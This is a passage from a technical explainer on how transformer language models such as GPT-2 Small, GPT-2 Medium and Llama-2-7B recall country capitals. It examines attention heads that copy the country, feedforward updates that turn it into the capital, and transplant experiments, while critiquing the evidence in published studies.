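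Each layer adds the outputs of its 12 heads to the residual stream with equal weight. Lv and colleagues propose that the feedforward layer right after the heads makes the output of a useful head stand out by strengthening some outputs and weakening others.

To test this, they approximated each feedforward layer's output as a weighted sum. Let $a^{l,h}$ be the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $x^{l-1}$ the stream that enters the layer. The approximation is

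$$\text{FFN}^{l} \approx b^{l} + \sum_{h=0}^{11} w^{l,h}\, a^{l,h} + w^{l,r}\, x^{l-1}$$

Each weight $w$ is a single number. The weights and the constant vector $b^{l}$ are the same for every prompt, and the researchers fitted them by minimising the squared error. The constant vector becomes important at layer 10, where the capital overtakes the country.

Since the stream already contains each head's output once, the weights are easier to interpret after adding the feedforward output to the stream:

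$$x^{l} \approx (1 + w^{l,r})\, x^{l-1} + \sum_{h=0}^{11} (1 + w^{l,h})\, a^{l,h} + b^{l}$$

A weight of zero leaves a head's output unchanged, and a weight of −1 cancels it. At layer 9, only three of the 13 weights are positive.

| Term at layer 9 | Weight | Multiplier in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Head 8 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Incoming stream | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Head 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Nine other heads | −0.26 to −0.01 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
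| Head 11 | −0.64 | 0.36 |

Head 8, which carries the country, has the largest weight. Lv and colleagues take this as evidence that the feedforward layer makes the country stand out.

The effect is small, however. The layer strengthens head 8 by 8 per cent, but it also strengthens the whole incoming stream by 5 per cent, so head 8 gains only about 3 per cent relative to that stream. It gains about 27 per cent relative to the other heads in layer 9, which keep about 85 per cent of their output on average. The layer mostly weakens those other heads, head 11 most of all. This helps the country only if they were promoting competing words, and the weights don't show whether they were.

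Amplifying the country may be unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that head 8 adds 5 to the logit of "France" and that the other heads write in unrelated directions. With all heads weighted equally, "France" still gains 5 points, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by $e^{5}$, or about 148. Strengthening head 8 by 8 per cent adds another 0.4 points and multiplies the odds by a further 1.5, a real but much smaller gain.

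The weight of head 8 does not seem to be noise. Lv and colleagues fitted the regression four times, leaving out a different quarter of the data each time, and this weight stayed between 0.07 and 0.08. The weight of head 2 varied more, and the weight of head 3 changed sign. But if the split was random, the same countries and templates appeared in both the fitted and the held-out data, so the stability is only weak evidence that the weight would be similar on new prompts.

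The amplification idea fits other layers less well. At layer 10, the other argument-carrying head, L10H0, has a weight of about −0.07, so the feedforward layer slightly weakens it. This makes sense if that layer is replacing the country with the capital, but then the feedforward layer that follows an argument-carrying head does not generally strengthen the argument. At layer 7, one head with no known role in carrying the country has a weight of about 0.8, ten times that of L9H8.

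It is also uncertain how closely the weighted sum matches the real feedforward layer. The reported error at layer 9 is 1.56 per cent, which is the root mean squared error divided by the length of the output vector. If the mean is over the vector's 768 coordinates, as is usual, this figure is too low, because it divides an average over coordinates by a total. The length of the error vector would be $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ times the root mean squared error, or about 43 per cent of the length of the output. An error that large could hide nonlinear effects much stronger than a weight of 0.08.

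In a second, more reassuring check, Lv and colleagues replaced every feedforward output with its approximation. The capital's average logit hardly changed, at 13.08 in one version of the model and 13.15 in the other. The KL divergence between the two versions' output distributions was 0.21, where zero would mean they were identical. This supports the approximation as a whole, but the constant vectors could explain much of the match, since all the prompts have the same kind of answer. A direct test of amplification would remove the extra 8 per cent from head 8 and measure how far the country's logit falls.

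### Heads that suppress the country

Two heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, normally lower the capital's relative logit, which rises when either head's output is replaced with its average. Lv and colleagues blocked the country information in both heads and decoded the later layers again. The country's probability then fell less at layer 10 but still dropped sharply at layer 11. The capital's probability rose only a little, so they conclude that the heads mainly suppress the country.

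Wang and colleagues had found the same two heads in their work on names and called them "negative name movers". These heads attend to a name and write a vector that points away from it. One suggested purpose is hedging, since training heavily penalizes a model that is too confident in a wrong name. In the capitals task, the suppression could also have a simpler use, which is to make the model less likely to answer with the country instead of its capital.

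L10H0 and L10H7 are in the same layer, and one raises the decoded strength of the country while the other lowers it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither head's output can affect the other's. The country's decoded strength after both have acted depends on their combined output and on what was already in the residual stream.

GPT-2 Medium has a suppressing head, L19H1, in layer 19, where "Warsaw" replaces "Poland" as the top prediction. Merullo and colleagues found that in sentences about two people, this head lowers the score of the wrong name and contributes more to the right choice than any other head. In the coloured-objects task it contributes only about 1 per cent. They did not test it on capitals. If it also lowers the scores of countries, it could narrow the lead of "Poland" just before the feedforward layer acts, although "Poland" is still first at that point in the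 trace.

Heads may not divide so clearly into carrying and suppressing ones on other tasks. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, where the model has to recall a new answer and avoid repeating earlier ones. Most heads at the last position contributed moderately to both.

### Argument-carrying heads in other models

In GPT-2 Medium, "Poland" ranks first from layer 15 to layer 18. Most of the copying heads that Merullo and colleagues found in the coloured-objects task are in these layers, including L15H14, L16H15, L17H4 and L18H5. L15H14 accounts for 28 per cent of the model's preference for the right colour and L16H15 for 13 per cent. About 78 per cent of the most important heads were the same for colours and for people's names, so these heads plausibly copy countries too.

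Lv and colleagues also found argument-carrying heads in larger models. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, the country appears at layer 19, and L19H15 is the first influential head to carry it. Two earlier heads, L17H8 and L18H7, also carry the country but have little lasting effect unless the prompt includes solved examples. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the country also appears at layer 19, and the heads that carry it include L19H8 and L21H15. The chat version behaves similarly.

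The country reaches the last position after about 83 per cent of the layers in GPT-2 Small and OPT-1.3B, but after about 63 per cent in Llama-2-7B. Argument formation and function application also overlap more in Llama-2-7B, where the feedforward layer of layer 19 already pushes the output towards the capital while the country's probability is first rising sharply.

More recent work suggests that heads can carry much more than the word itself. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied two groups of heads in Llama-2-7B, "token" heads that copy text exactly and "concept" heads that copy the meaning of whole words. They used each group's weights to filter the model's vectors, then tested word2vec-style arithmetic, such as finding a country's capital by adding to the country's vector the difference between another capital and its own country.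 With the raw vectors, this worked about half the time at best, but with the concept filter it worked about as well as asking the model directly.

If concept heads deliver the country, they deliver a rich vector, and "Poland" is only its most readable part. Feucht and colleagues speculate that later feedforward layers have learned to work with this part of the residual stream. They also suggest that the update vectors of Merullo and colleagues may be the same as the difference between a capital and its country, which would explain why simple addition can turn one into the other. But the experiment used single words after the phrase "She travelled to", so it does not show which heads act when the model answers a question about a capital.

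Transformers probably rely on a few specialised heads, such as L9H8, more for some relations than for others. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how strongly its features are concentrated in individual heads.

### Why copy the country and not the capital?

A model could avoid argument formation by finding the capital at the country's own position and moving only the capital to the last position. Merullo and colleagues conjecture that this doesn't always happen because it depends on what the early layers have done. These layers can attach facts to a word at its own position, and attention heads can then pick up the relevant fact. If the fact hasn't been attached, the same heads copy the bare word and the model has to apply the function afterwards, so the word appears before the answer.

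The conjecture fits uppercasing well. It would be of little use for early layers to attach "Brown" to every "brown" in a prompt, because the model needs the capitalised form only if the solved example shows uppercasing.

The conjecture fits capitals less well. The 15 countries in the study by Lv and colleagues are among the most famous, so early layers should have had ample opportunity to learn their capitals, yet the country still appears before the capital. The conjecture also doesn't account for L9H8, which can produce some capitals from a country's unprocessed embedding. A head can therefore supply part of the answer even when no earlier layer has attached it to the country.

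Diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right, come closer to the route without argument formation. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the subject's position has the stronger effect on the answer until about layer 24, and the blank's position becomes the stronger influence between layers 25 and 28. The paper describes the representation that reaches the blank as already retrieved, which suggests that most of the recall happens before the transfer.

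Researchers could test the conjecture in GPT-2 by disabling the early feedforward layers only at the country's position. If the conjecture is right, the heads should then move less information about the capital and more about the country itself to the last position, and "Poland" should rise higher there before "Warsaw" replaces it.

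## Function application: how a feedforward update replaces the argument with the answer

By the end of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small, attention heads have carried the country to the last position, and one of them has also added some evidence for its capital. The capital overtakes the country in layer 10. Lv and colleagues decoded the residual stream at the last position before that layer's attention heads add their outputs, after they do, and after the feedforward layer adds its own. They also decoded the combined attention output and the feedforward output separately.

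| Decoded vector | Country | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Stream entering layer 10 | 46% | 20% |
| Attention output alone | 23% | 21% |
| Stream after attention | 54% | 28% |
| Feedforward output alone | 0% | 0% |
| Stream after the feedforward layer | 29% | 32% |

Attention raises the probability of each word by 8 percentage points, leaving the country about twice as probable as the capital. The feedforward layer then makes the capital slightly more probable than the country. The logarithm of the ratio between two decoded probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so changes in it measure how much each step contributes. If we treat the averages as coming from a single prompt, attention shifts the logit difference towards the capital by about 0.18 and the feedforward layer shifts it by about 0.75, which is roughly four fifths of the total shift in this layer.

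The capital's probability rises by only 4 points, while the country's falls by 25 and the combined probability of all other words rises from 18 to 39 per cent. Relative to those other words, the capital becomes less likely. These prompts contain no solved example, so "The capital of France is" can continue in many ways, and layer 10 seems to shift probability from the country to several possible continuations.

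The fourth row is puzzling because the feedforward output reverses the order of the two words, yet neither word appears when that output is decoded alone.

### Why the update looks empty on its own

The feedforward output is added to a stream that already contains the country, so it doesn't have to encode the capital by itself. If the stream contains $x$ and should contain $y$, the most direct addition is $y - x$, as Lv and colleagues point out. That vector need not be very similar to $y$.

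Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, describe what such an addition does to the decoded probabilities. Let $m$ be the update vector and $u_w$ the unembedding direction of word $w$. Leaving the normalisation aside,

$$p_{\text{after}}(w) \propto p_{\text{before}}(w)\, e^{\,m \cdot u_w}$$

The update multiplies each word's probability by its own factor, and softmax then rescales the results to sum to 1. A word that was already near the top can move up even if its factor is far from the largest.

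Here is an example with invented numbers and a vocabulary of three words.

| | "France" | "Paris" | "where" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before the update | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Update | −0.4 | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| Logits after the update | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Probabilities before | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Update decoded alone | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| Probabilities after | 31% | 52% | 17% |

"Paris" was 0.4 behind and is now 0.5 ahead. Decoding the update alone would give "where", which would wrongly suggest that the layer had nothing to do with capitals. In GPT-2's real vocabulary, the probability is also spread over some 50,000 other words, so the 1 and 3 per cent could easily round to zero.

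Whole feedforward outputs are hard to read in general. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for common themes among the 30 top-scoring tokens of vectors from GPT-2 Small. For whole feedforward outputs, the students could link only 11.8 per cent of the tokens to a theme, not counting stop words and punctuation. The figure was higher for random vectors, at 16 per cent. Each feedforward layer in this model stores 3,072 output vectors and adds them together, and for these individual vectors the figure was 36.7 per cent. Layer 10 could therefore contain a component for capitals that is readable on its own but not in the total.

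Lv and colleagues advise against relying on early decoding for the output of a single feedforward layer or attention head, and suggest looking at cosine similarities as well. Nadaf's experiments also give reason for caution, because the steering vectors decode to word fragments but still make a model name capitals.

### The average cosines do not explain the crossing

Lv and colleagues report the following cosines between the vectors in layer 10 and the unembedding directions of the country and the capital. The last column is the capital's cosine divided by the country's.

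| Vector | Country | Capital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after attention | 0.213 | 0.197 | 0.92 |
| Feedforward output | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.71 |
| Stream after the feedforward layer | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.97 |

In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, in size. By this measure, the feedforward output is about as close to the two words as a random vector would be. It can still change a logit by the required amount if it is long enough, because a logit is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors.

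However, the feedforward output is closer to the country than to the capital, so it can raise the capital's logit more than the country's only if the capital's unembedding vector is at least 41 per cent longer. Lv and colleagues do appeal to length, since the stream has a higher cosine with the country even after the update. But in the other two rows, the capital's vector would have to be only 3 to 8 per cent longer for the country to have the higher logit before the update and the capital to have it afterwards.

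No choice of vector lengths makes the three rows fit a single prompt. The ratio of the capital's logit to the country's is the ratio in the last column times a fixed factor, the length of the capital's unembedding vector divided by the length of the country's. When two vectors with positive logits are added, the ratio for the sum must lie between the ratios for the two vectors, but here it lies above both.

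One explanation is that the cosines are averages over many prompts, and this rule doesn't have to hold for averages. The update might push strongly towards the capital on some prompts and weakly towards the country on others.

Another is the final normalisation, which in GPT-2 has the form

$$N(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s(x)} + c$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, $s(x)$ is their standard deviation, $g$ and $c$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Dividing by $s(x)$ affects all words equally, but $g$ stretches some coordinates and shrinks others, so cosines with the plain unembedding directions can mislead. The vector $c$ adds $c \cdot u_w$ to the logit of each word $w$, regardless of the prompt. As the stream's coordinates spread out, the part of the logit that depends on the prompt shrinks relative to this fixed amount,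 which could change the words' ranking even without a push towards the capital.

The decoded probabilities take all of this into account, so the crossing is real. The average cosines just don't show what causes it.

### The projection onto the plane of the two words

To isolate the part of the update that affects the two words, Lv and colleagues projected it onto the plane that contains both unembedding vectors. With $D$ as the matrix whose two columns are these vectors,

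$$D = [\,u_{\text{country}},\; u_{\text{capital}}\,], \qquad P = D\,(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}, \qquad m_{\text{proj}} = P\,m$$

The projection leaves $m \cdot u_{\text{country}}$ and $m \cdot u_{\text{capital}}$ unchanged and removes everything in the other 766 dimensions. Judging by the average cosines, only about 5 per cent of the update's length lies in the plane, as expected for a random vector.

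Lv and colleagues then measured the cosine between the projection and the direction $u_{\text{capital}} - u_{\text{country}}$. A positive cosine means that the update raises the capital's logit relative to the country's, and zero means that it changes both equally. For the full feedforward output the cosine was 0.361, an angle of about 69 degrees. The update therefore favors the capital, but they call the value "not exceptionally high".

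The constant vector $b^{10}$ has a much higher cosine similarity, 0.946, or an angle of about 19 degrees. This vector comes from a regression that approximates the feedforward output as a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming stream, plus a constant. The paper sums up function application as adding this constant to the stream.

The gap between 0.361 and 0.946 must come from the other terms and from approximation error. One of those terms is the incoming stream, which has a fitted weight of about 0.10. The layer therefore strengthens what is already in the stream by about a tenth, including the country's lead over the capital.

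The model adds the full output to the stream, and the constant exists only in the fitted equation. The constant's cosine gives its direction but not its strength, so a constant that points almost exactly from country to capital could still be too short to reverse their order. It would be more useful to calculate $b^{10} \cdot (u_{\text{capital}} - u_{\text{country}})$, rescaled by the normalisation, and compare it with the shift of about 0.75 that the layer produces. An even better test would be to subtract the constant at layer 10 and check whether the country still ranks above the capital.

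### How one constant could serve every country

All 225 prompts share the same constant, so the constant can't encode which country a prompt is about. Merullo and colleagues similarly describe the feedforward update in GPT-2 Medium as "content-independent". It isn't obvious how an update that contains no information about Poland could produce "Warsaw".

The geometry of word2vec offers an answer. Suppose that the same offset $d$ leads from every country to its capital, so that $u_{\text{Warsaw}} = u_{\text{Poland}} + d$ and $u_{\text{Paris}} = u_{\text{France}} + d$. Then for any stream $x$ and constant $b$,

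$$(x + b)\cdot(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}}) = x \cdot d + b \cdot d$$

$$(x + b)\cdot(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Paris}}) = (x + b)\cdot(u_{\text{Poland}} - u_{\text{France}})$$

By the first equation, a constant with a large enough $b \cdot d$ ranks each capital above its own country. By the second, "Warsaw" ranks above "Paris" exactly when "Poland" ranks above "France", so the stream determines which country-capital pair is in front.

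Suppose the logits are 5.0 for "Poland", 4.6 for "Warsaw", 2.0 for "France" and 1.6 for "Paris". An update that subtracts 0.4 from the logit of every country and adds 0.5 to the logit of every capital changes them to 4.6, 5.1, 1.6 and 2.1. "Warsaw" now has the highest logit because "Poland" had the highest before the update. The update only has to shift the prediction from countries to capitals, since the link between Poland and Warsaw comes from the positions of the words in the unembedding matrix.

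Real offsets may be close to parallel, though they are not identical. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives a formal definition in which the differences between paired unembedding vectors must share a direction but can vary in length. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists country to capital among the relations for which researchers have found such a direction. If only the lengths vary, the same update can still rank every capital above its country, although a large update could also favour capitals with unusually long offsets.

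GPT-2 Small doesn't depend on this geometry alone, because head L9H8 has already supplied some evidence for particular capitals before the constant arrives.

A newer experiment supports the idea that models keep the relation separate from the country. Agarwal took the vector at the last position of a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it into a prompt about the capital of France. At the best middle layer of each of four models, 79 to 86 per cent of answers across the relations tested were of the "French" type, which combines the inserted relation with the original country. At most 11 per cent were of the "Japanese" type, which would mean the vector had carried the country over too. A feedforward layer that responds to such a relation signal would add much the same update on every prompt about capitals, and this update would appear as a constant in the regression.

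However, a cosine of 0.946 does not establish that the push is shared. A layer could look up each capital separately and write $u_{\text{capital}} - u_{\text{country}}$. If the 15 offsets pointed in unrelated directions, there would be no shared push, and the layer's average output would be the average of the offsets. Projected onto the plane of France and Paris, this average would consist mostly of the offset from France to Paris, because the other 14 would lie almost entirely outside the plane. In 768 dimensions, the cosine would typically be about 0.99.

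The regression constant could score highly for the same reason, although it is not exactly the average output. A fairer test would fit the constant on 14 countries and project it onto the plane of the fifteenth. Merullo and colleagues' experiments are closer to such a test because they apply an update from one country's prompt to other countries.

### Chance and the other models

A cosine of 0.946 would be extraordinary between two unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions. After projection onto a plane, only two dimensions remain, and high values are much easier to get by chance. If a direction in the plane is random, the probability that its cosine with a fixed direction exceeds $c$ is

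$$\frac{\arccos(c)}{180^\circ}$$

For a cosine of 0.946, this is 18.9 degrees divided by 180, or about one time in ten. For 0.661, the value in GPT-2 Medium, it is about one time in four. The table below gives the cosines Lv and colleagues report for the constant vector in all their models. Unless otherwise noted, the task is capitals and the comparison is with the direction from country to capital.

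| Model and prompts | Layer | Cosine | Random directions that score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 0.946 | 11% |
| GPT-2 Small, "X's capital is" | 10 | 0.944 | 11% |
| GPT-2 Small, products and their developers | 8 | 0.635 | 28% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 0.661 | 27% |
| GPT-2 Large | 27 | 0.821 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 0.88 | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 0.77 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19 | 0.82 | 20% |
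| Llama-2-7B-chat | 22 | 0.86 | 17% |
| OPT-1.3B, one prompt about England | 20 | 0.1 | 47% |

No single value is very unlikely by chance. They are all positive, which is more informative, but the rows are not independent. Two of them concern the same layer of the same model with reworded prompts, and the chat version of Llama is the base version with further training. Lv and colleagues also reported layers that already looked important.

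The timing in GPT-2 Medium is better evidence than the cosine itself. Of the model's 24 layers, layer 15 has the constant that points most directly from country to capital, and the capital first overtakes the country at that same layer. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about one time in 24.

A random direction is also an imperfect baseline for real layers. The best of 24 random directions would almost certainly exceed 0.661, so the other layers' constants can't be randomly oriented in the plane. Many of them may raise or lower all place names together, which would give a cosine near zero. Comparing the constant with mismatched pairs, such as France and Tokyo, would be more informative. A general push from countries to capitals should score well on these pairs too.

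The layer 15 result also doesn't apply to the Poland trace, in which GPT-2 Medium switches to "Warsaw" four layers later, at layer 19. Lv and colleagues used a different set of countries and prompts without a solved example.

### When the crossing layer is not the layer that matters

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the capital's probability first slightly exceeds the country's at layer 22, and the two stay close for several layers. The country's probability doesn't fall sharply until layer 27, where the constant also points most directly from country to capital. Lv and colleagues therefore place function application at layer 27, and recommend looking for the layers around which the two probabilities begin to diverge rather than the first layer at which they cross.

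This correction is sensible, since a tiny change can decide which of two nearly tied candidates ranks higher. But it makes the stage harder to define, because "begin to diverge" needs a threshold. It could also make the reasoning circular. If researchers use the direction of the constant to help choose the layer, they can't then cite that direction as independent evidence that the layer applies the function. In GPT-2 Large, the country's probability also falls sharply at the same layer, which is a separate reason to choose it.

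In OPT-1.3B, the change near the top of the ranking can have little to do with the capital. Lv and colleagues examined layer 20 on a sentence that stops just before naming England's capital. The constant's projection onto the plane of "England" and "not" had a cosine of 0.778 with the direction from "England" to "not". The corresponding cosine for the direction from "England" to "London" was only 0.1. The layer seems to push towards a safe continuation, such as "The capital of England is not", and hardly towards the answer.

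Lv and colleagues say that "London" also becomes more likely at this layer, as a by-product of "England" becoming less likely, but the probabilities they report do not support this.

| Word | Before the feedforward layer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| "England" | 67.40% | 74.40% |
| "London" | 4.17% | 3.21% |
| "not" | 1.32% | 4.97% |

Here "England" rises and "London" falls. Only "not" behaves as they describe, and it gains on "England" by a factor of about 3.4. Whichever account is correct, this layer does not apply capital_of on this prompt. "England" is still far ahead after the layer, so "London" would have to overtake it in a later one, if at all.

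The case also shows that a drop in the argument's probability is not enough to identify function application. In GPT-2 Small, much of the probability that the country loses at layer 10 also goes to words other than the capital. GPT-2 Small differs in that the country and the capital together held 82 per cent of the probability just before the update, so a shift away from the country was far more likely to leave the capital as the most probable word.

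Geva and colleagues found that a leading word often loses first place without having its own logit lowered. They examined 2,000 passages of ordinary text in a 24-layer GPT-2 and recorded how much the ten largest components of each feedforward update added to certain words' logits. When an update lifted the model's eventual prediction into first place for good, each component added 1.3 to that word's logit on average. When an update pushed the leading word furthest down the ranking, each component still added 0.1 on average to that word's logit, so it fell mostly because other words gained more. They did not test capitals separately, but "Poland" could lose first place in the same way.

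### One step or several

Merullo and colleagues write that models apply the function "abruptly" at a middle or late layer. The top token does change abruptly, but any quantity that rises gradually past a threshold has a first layer above it. Let $\text{lead}^{l}$ be the logit of the capital minus that of the country after layer $l$. Leaving the normalisation aside,

$$\text{lead}^{l} = \text{lead}^{l-1} + \big(\text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}\big)\cdot(u_{\text{capital}} - u_{\text{country}})$$

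Suppose the capital's lead over the country starts at −3.5 and six layers in a row each add 0.9. The lead becomes −2.6, −1.7, −0.8, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.9. The top token switches from the country to the capital at the fourth layer, although all six layers contribute equally. If one of the six added nothing, the switch would come one layer later or stay where it was, and the capital would still end up ahead. If a single layer made the whole change, removing it would leave the country ahead.

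Merullo and colleagues' own results suggest that the replacement takes several steps. The logit difference in the Poland trace rises gradually, and they report that applying the saved update at only one layer promotes the answer but does not rank it first. The gain is about the same at any single layer from 18 onwards. They suggest that the model makes several similar updates in a row, which does not fit well with the word "abruptly".

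Llama-2-7B also applies the function over more than one layer. The early push towards the capital comes at layer 19, while the country is still rising. The constant at layer 22 also points towards the capital, and this time the country falls and the capital rises. Someone looking only at the top token would assign the layer 19 push to argument formation.

Agarwal's results suggest why several layers might make similar updates. Besides swapping vectors between prompts, Agarwal added a direction that changes the requested relation, for example from capital to language. This worked in 62 to 77 per cent of cases in the middle layers and 41 to 76 per cent in the late layers. If a signal for "capital of" works across so many layers, more than one feedforward layer could respond to it.

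Different kinds of mechanism can contribute to the same answer. *Summing Up the Facts*, a study of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", finds four independent mechanisms whose outputs add up. Each may be too weak to produce the right answer alone, but all four raise its score, while the wrong answers they also raise differ and do not accumulate in the same way. Head L9H8 and the feedforward layer of layer 10 are a smaller example of this in GPT-2 Small.

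Some evidence favours a shorter transition. Agarwal also measured which position controls the answer by replacing the vector either at the country's position or at the last position. In the early layers, replacing the vector at the country's position changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while replacing it at the last position almost never did. In later layers the pattern reversed, and the two rates crossed within about two layers in each model. But this experiment measures when country-specific information at the last position begins to determine the answer. It doesn't separate the arrival of "Poland" from its replacement by "Warsaw", so the shift between positions could be quick even if the replacement takes longer.

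The depth at which the answer appears also depends on its length. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) recorded the earliest layer at which the correct token of a recalled fact reached a given rank. Single-token answers first appeared at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of multi-token answers did not appear until layer 25 in both models. A single layer dedicated to applying functions would not produce this difference, but a gradual process could if the first token of a longer answer starts lower in the ranking or is promoted more weakly.

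## Transplanting the update and removing feedforward layers

The direction of an update is only indirect evidence of what a feedforward layer does. Inserting the update into a prompt where the model would not have produced it is a stronger test. Merullo and colleagues saved the update vector $o_{\text{city}}$ that layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium writes on the Poland prompt, then inserted it on prompts unrelated to capitals. If the vector carries out the step from a country to its capital, it should also turn "China" into "Beijing" on these prompts.

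The transplant works as follows.

1. Run the model on the Poland question, with the solved example about France, and save the output of feedforward layer 19 at the last position.
2. Build a prompt from three random words and a country, and stop just before the country is due again: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free".
3. Run the model on the new prompt, but replace the outputs of feedforward layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector.
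4. Decode the last position and compare the rank of "Beijing" with its rank in a normal run.

The repetition leads the model to copy "China" to the last position, so the repetition replaces argument formation. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be a capital.

Merullo and colleagues did the same for uppercasing, with a vector from the step "brown" to "Brown", and for the past tense, with a vector from "abolish" to "abolished". They also tested each vector on words unlike the one it came from, namely US states, 100 non-colour words, and 128 irregular verbs.

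### Results and errors

| Task | Right answer's place, normal run | Place with transplant | Right answer first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 10th | 3rd | 21.3% | 37% |
| US state capitals | 17th | 4th | – | 20% |
| Uppercasing, colours | 5th | – | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense, regular verbs | 7th | 3rd | 7.8% | 19% |
| Past tense, irregular verbs | 6th | 3rd | – | 22% |

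The places are approximate and come from mean reciprocal ranks. "3rd" means a mean of about 0.33, but results on single prompts can differ widely. For world capitals, the prompts with the right answer in first place contribute 0.213 of that 0.33, so the other prompts average about 0.15, which corresponds to sixth or seventh place. For past tenses, the same calculation puts the remaining prompts between third and fourth place. So the capitals vector either puts the right answer first or leaves it some way down, while the past-tense vector usually brings it close to the top but seldom to first place.

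When the transplant fails on a capital, the top token is usually still the country. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium only weakly associates some countries with their capitals, especially countries that its training text rarely mentions. This would explain why the vector fails more often on the world list, which includes many small territories, than on the 50 US states. An easy test would be to see whether the failures cluster among countries whose capitals the model also gets wrong when the prompt includes a solved example.

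Sometimes another city comes first. For Armenia, the model produced "Vienna" instead of Yerevan.

Tokenization also causes errors. If a capital's name is split into several tokens, the vector has to promote the first one, and a fragment such as "Pret", for Pretoria, may not lie in the same direction as whole city names.

The transplant also writes the vector six times, whereas layer 19 wrote it only once on the Poland prompt. A single replacement moves the capital up the model's predictions but not to the top. Needing more than one write isn't necessarily a flaw, because other layers also helped produce a capital on the Poland prompt, and nothing in "table mug free" would lead them to do so. But it does mean that $o_{\text{city}}$ is only one contribution to the step from country to capital and is seldom enough on its own.

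In GPT-J, the same procedure had a strong effect on uppercasing but a weaker one on capitals and past tenses. Merullo and colleagues chose the source prompt and the layers by hand for GPT-2 Medium, and they acknowledge that these choices do not transfer perfectly. The architecture may also matter. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, point out that GPT-J runs the attention heads and feedforward part of each layer in parallel. The feedforward part therefore cannot respond to a country that the heads of the same layer have just brought in.

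### Promoting cities or mapping a country to its city

A vector that raised the score of every capital would also raise the score of "Beijing". But the right capital comes first on about a fifth of the prompts, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the country plays no part. If the vector alone decided the answer, the same city would come first on every prompt.

The vector's own contribution is less clear. The transplant adds the same vector whether the prompt repeats "China" or "Japan". Ignoring normalisation, if the vector directly raises the score of "Beijing" relative to "Tokyo" on the first prompt, it does so by the same amount on the second, where "Tokyo" is correct. Whatever favours "Beijing" after "China" must already be in the residual stream or come from later attention heads, which can respond to the inserted vector.

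This agrees with the word2vec account of a shared push, but it means some of the paper's wording is too strong. Merullo and colleagues write that $o_{\text{city}}$ "retrieves the capital cities of locations stored in the residual stream". In a shared push, the vector only lowers countries relative to capitals, so the capital that was already closest ranks first. The normal runs also fit this description, since the right capital ranks about tenth before any intervention.

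Three comparisons would help to separate a general push towards cities from something more specific.

- Rank the right capital among all capitals, before and after the transplant. If "Beijing" was already the leading capital, the vector did not select it.
- Replace $o_{\text{city}}$ with a generic vector of the same length, such as the average direction of capitals minus the average direction of countries. If this works equally well, the saved vector contains nothing more that matters.
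- Insert zeros at layers 18 to 23. This would show how much of the change comes from removing the model's own updates.

The only control in the paper is the normal run, so none of these comparisons is available.

The choice of score can change the conclusion. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes experiments that moved vectors between prompts about 30 countries in six languages. Its strict score requires the source prompt's capital to rise more than the capital that the receiving prompt asks for. One method of converting the vectors got a negative score because it made the inserted vector so large that both capitals rose, and the receiving prompt's own capital often rose more. Tracking only the source capital would have made this method look successful.

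Merullo and colleagues also used $o_{\text{city}}$ on capitals questions without a solved example, and GPT-2 Medium's accuracy rose from 5.6 to 33.0 per cent. These prompts already specify the relation by asking for a capital, so part of the gain may come from a change in the form of the answer. An answer that begins with "The" counts as wrong, and making city names more likely in general would lead the model to name a city immediately. The model still ranked the correct city above all others in a third of cases, but the vector was not necessarily the reason.

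Merullo and colleagues also included a subtraction test for letter case. If the uppercasing vector is an offset from "brown" to "Brown", subtracting it should turn "Brown" back into "brown". Reversibility would be good evidence of a shared direction for capital letters. It would be weaker evidence about capital cities, because the same change of case applies to thousands of words, while the model has to learn each country's capital separately.

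### Constant offsets from the country's own position

A related line of work tests whether adding a constant can replace most of the network. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, start from the vector $s$ at the subject's own position in an intermediate layer of GPT-J. They try to predict the vector that the last layer produces when the model names the answer. One candidate, inspired by the transplant experiments, adds the same offset $b$ for every subject. A second candidate also multiplies by a matrix $W$, which is likewise the same for every subject:

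$$\text{offset only: } s + b, \qquad \text{matrix and offset: } \beta W s + b$$

The number $\beta$ corrects the scale, and each formula has its own $b$. The formula with the matrix matched the model's predictions better for every type of relation. It agreed with the model on more than 60 per cent of subjects for almost half of the 47 relations.

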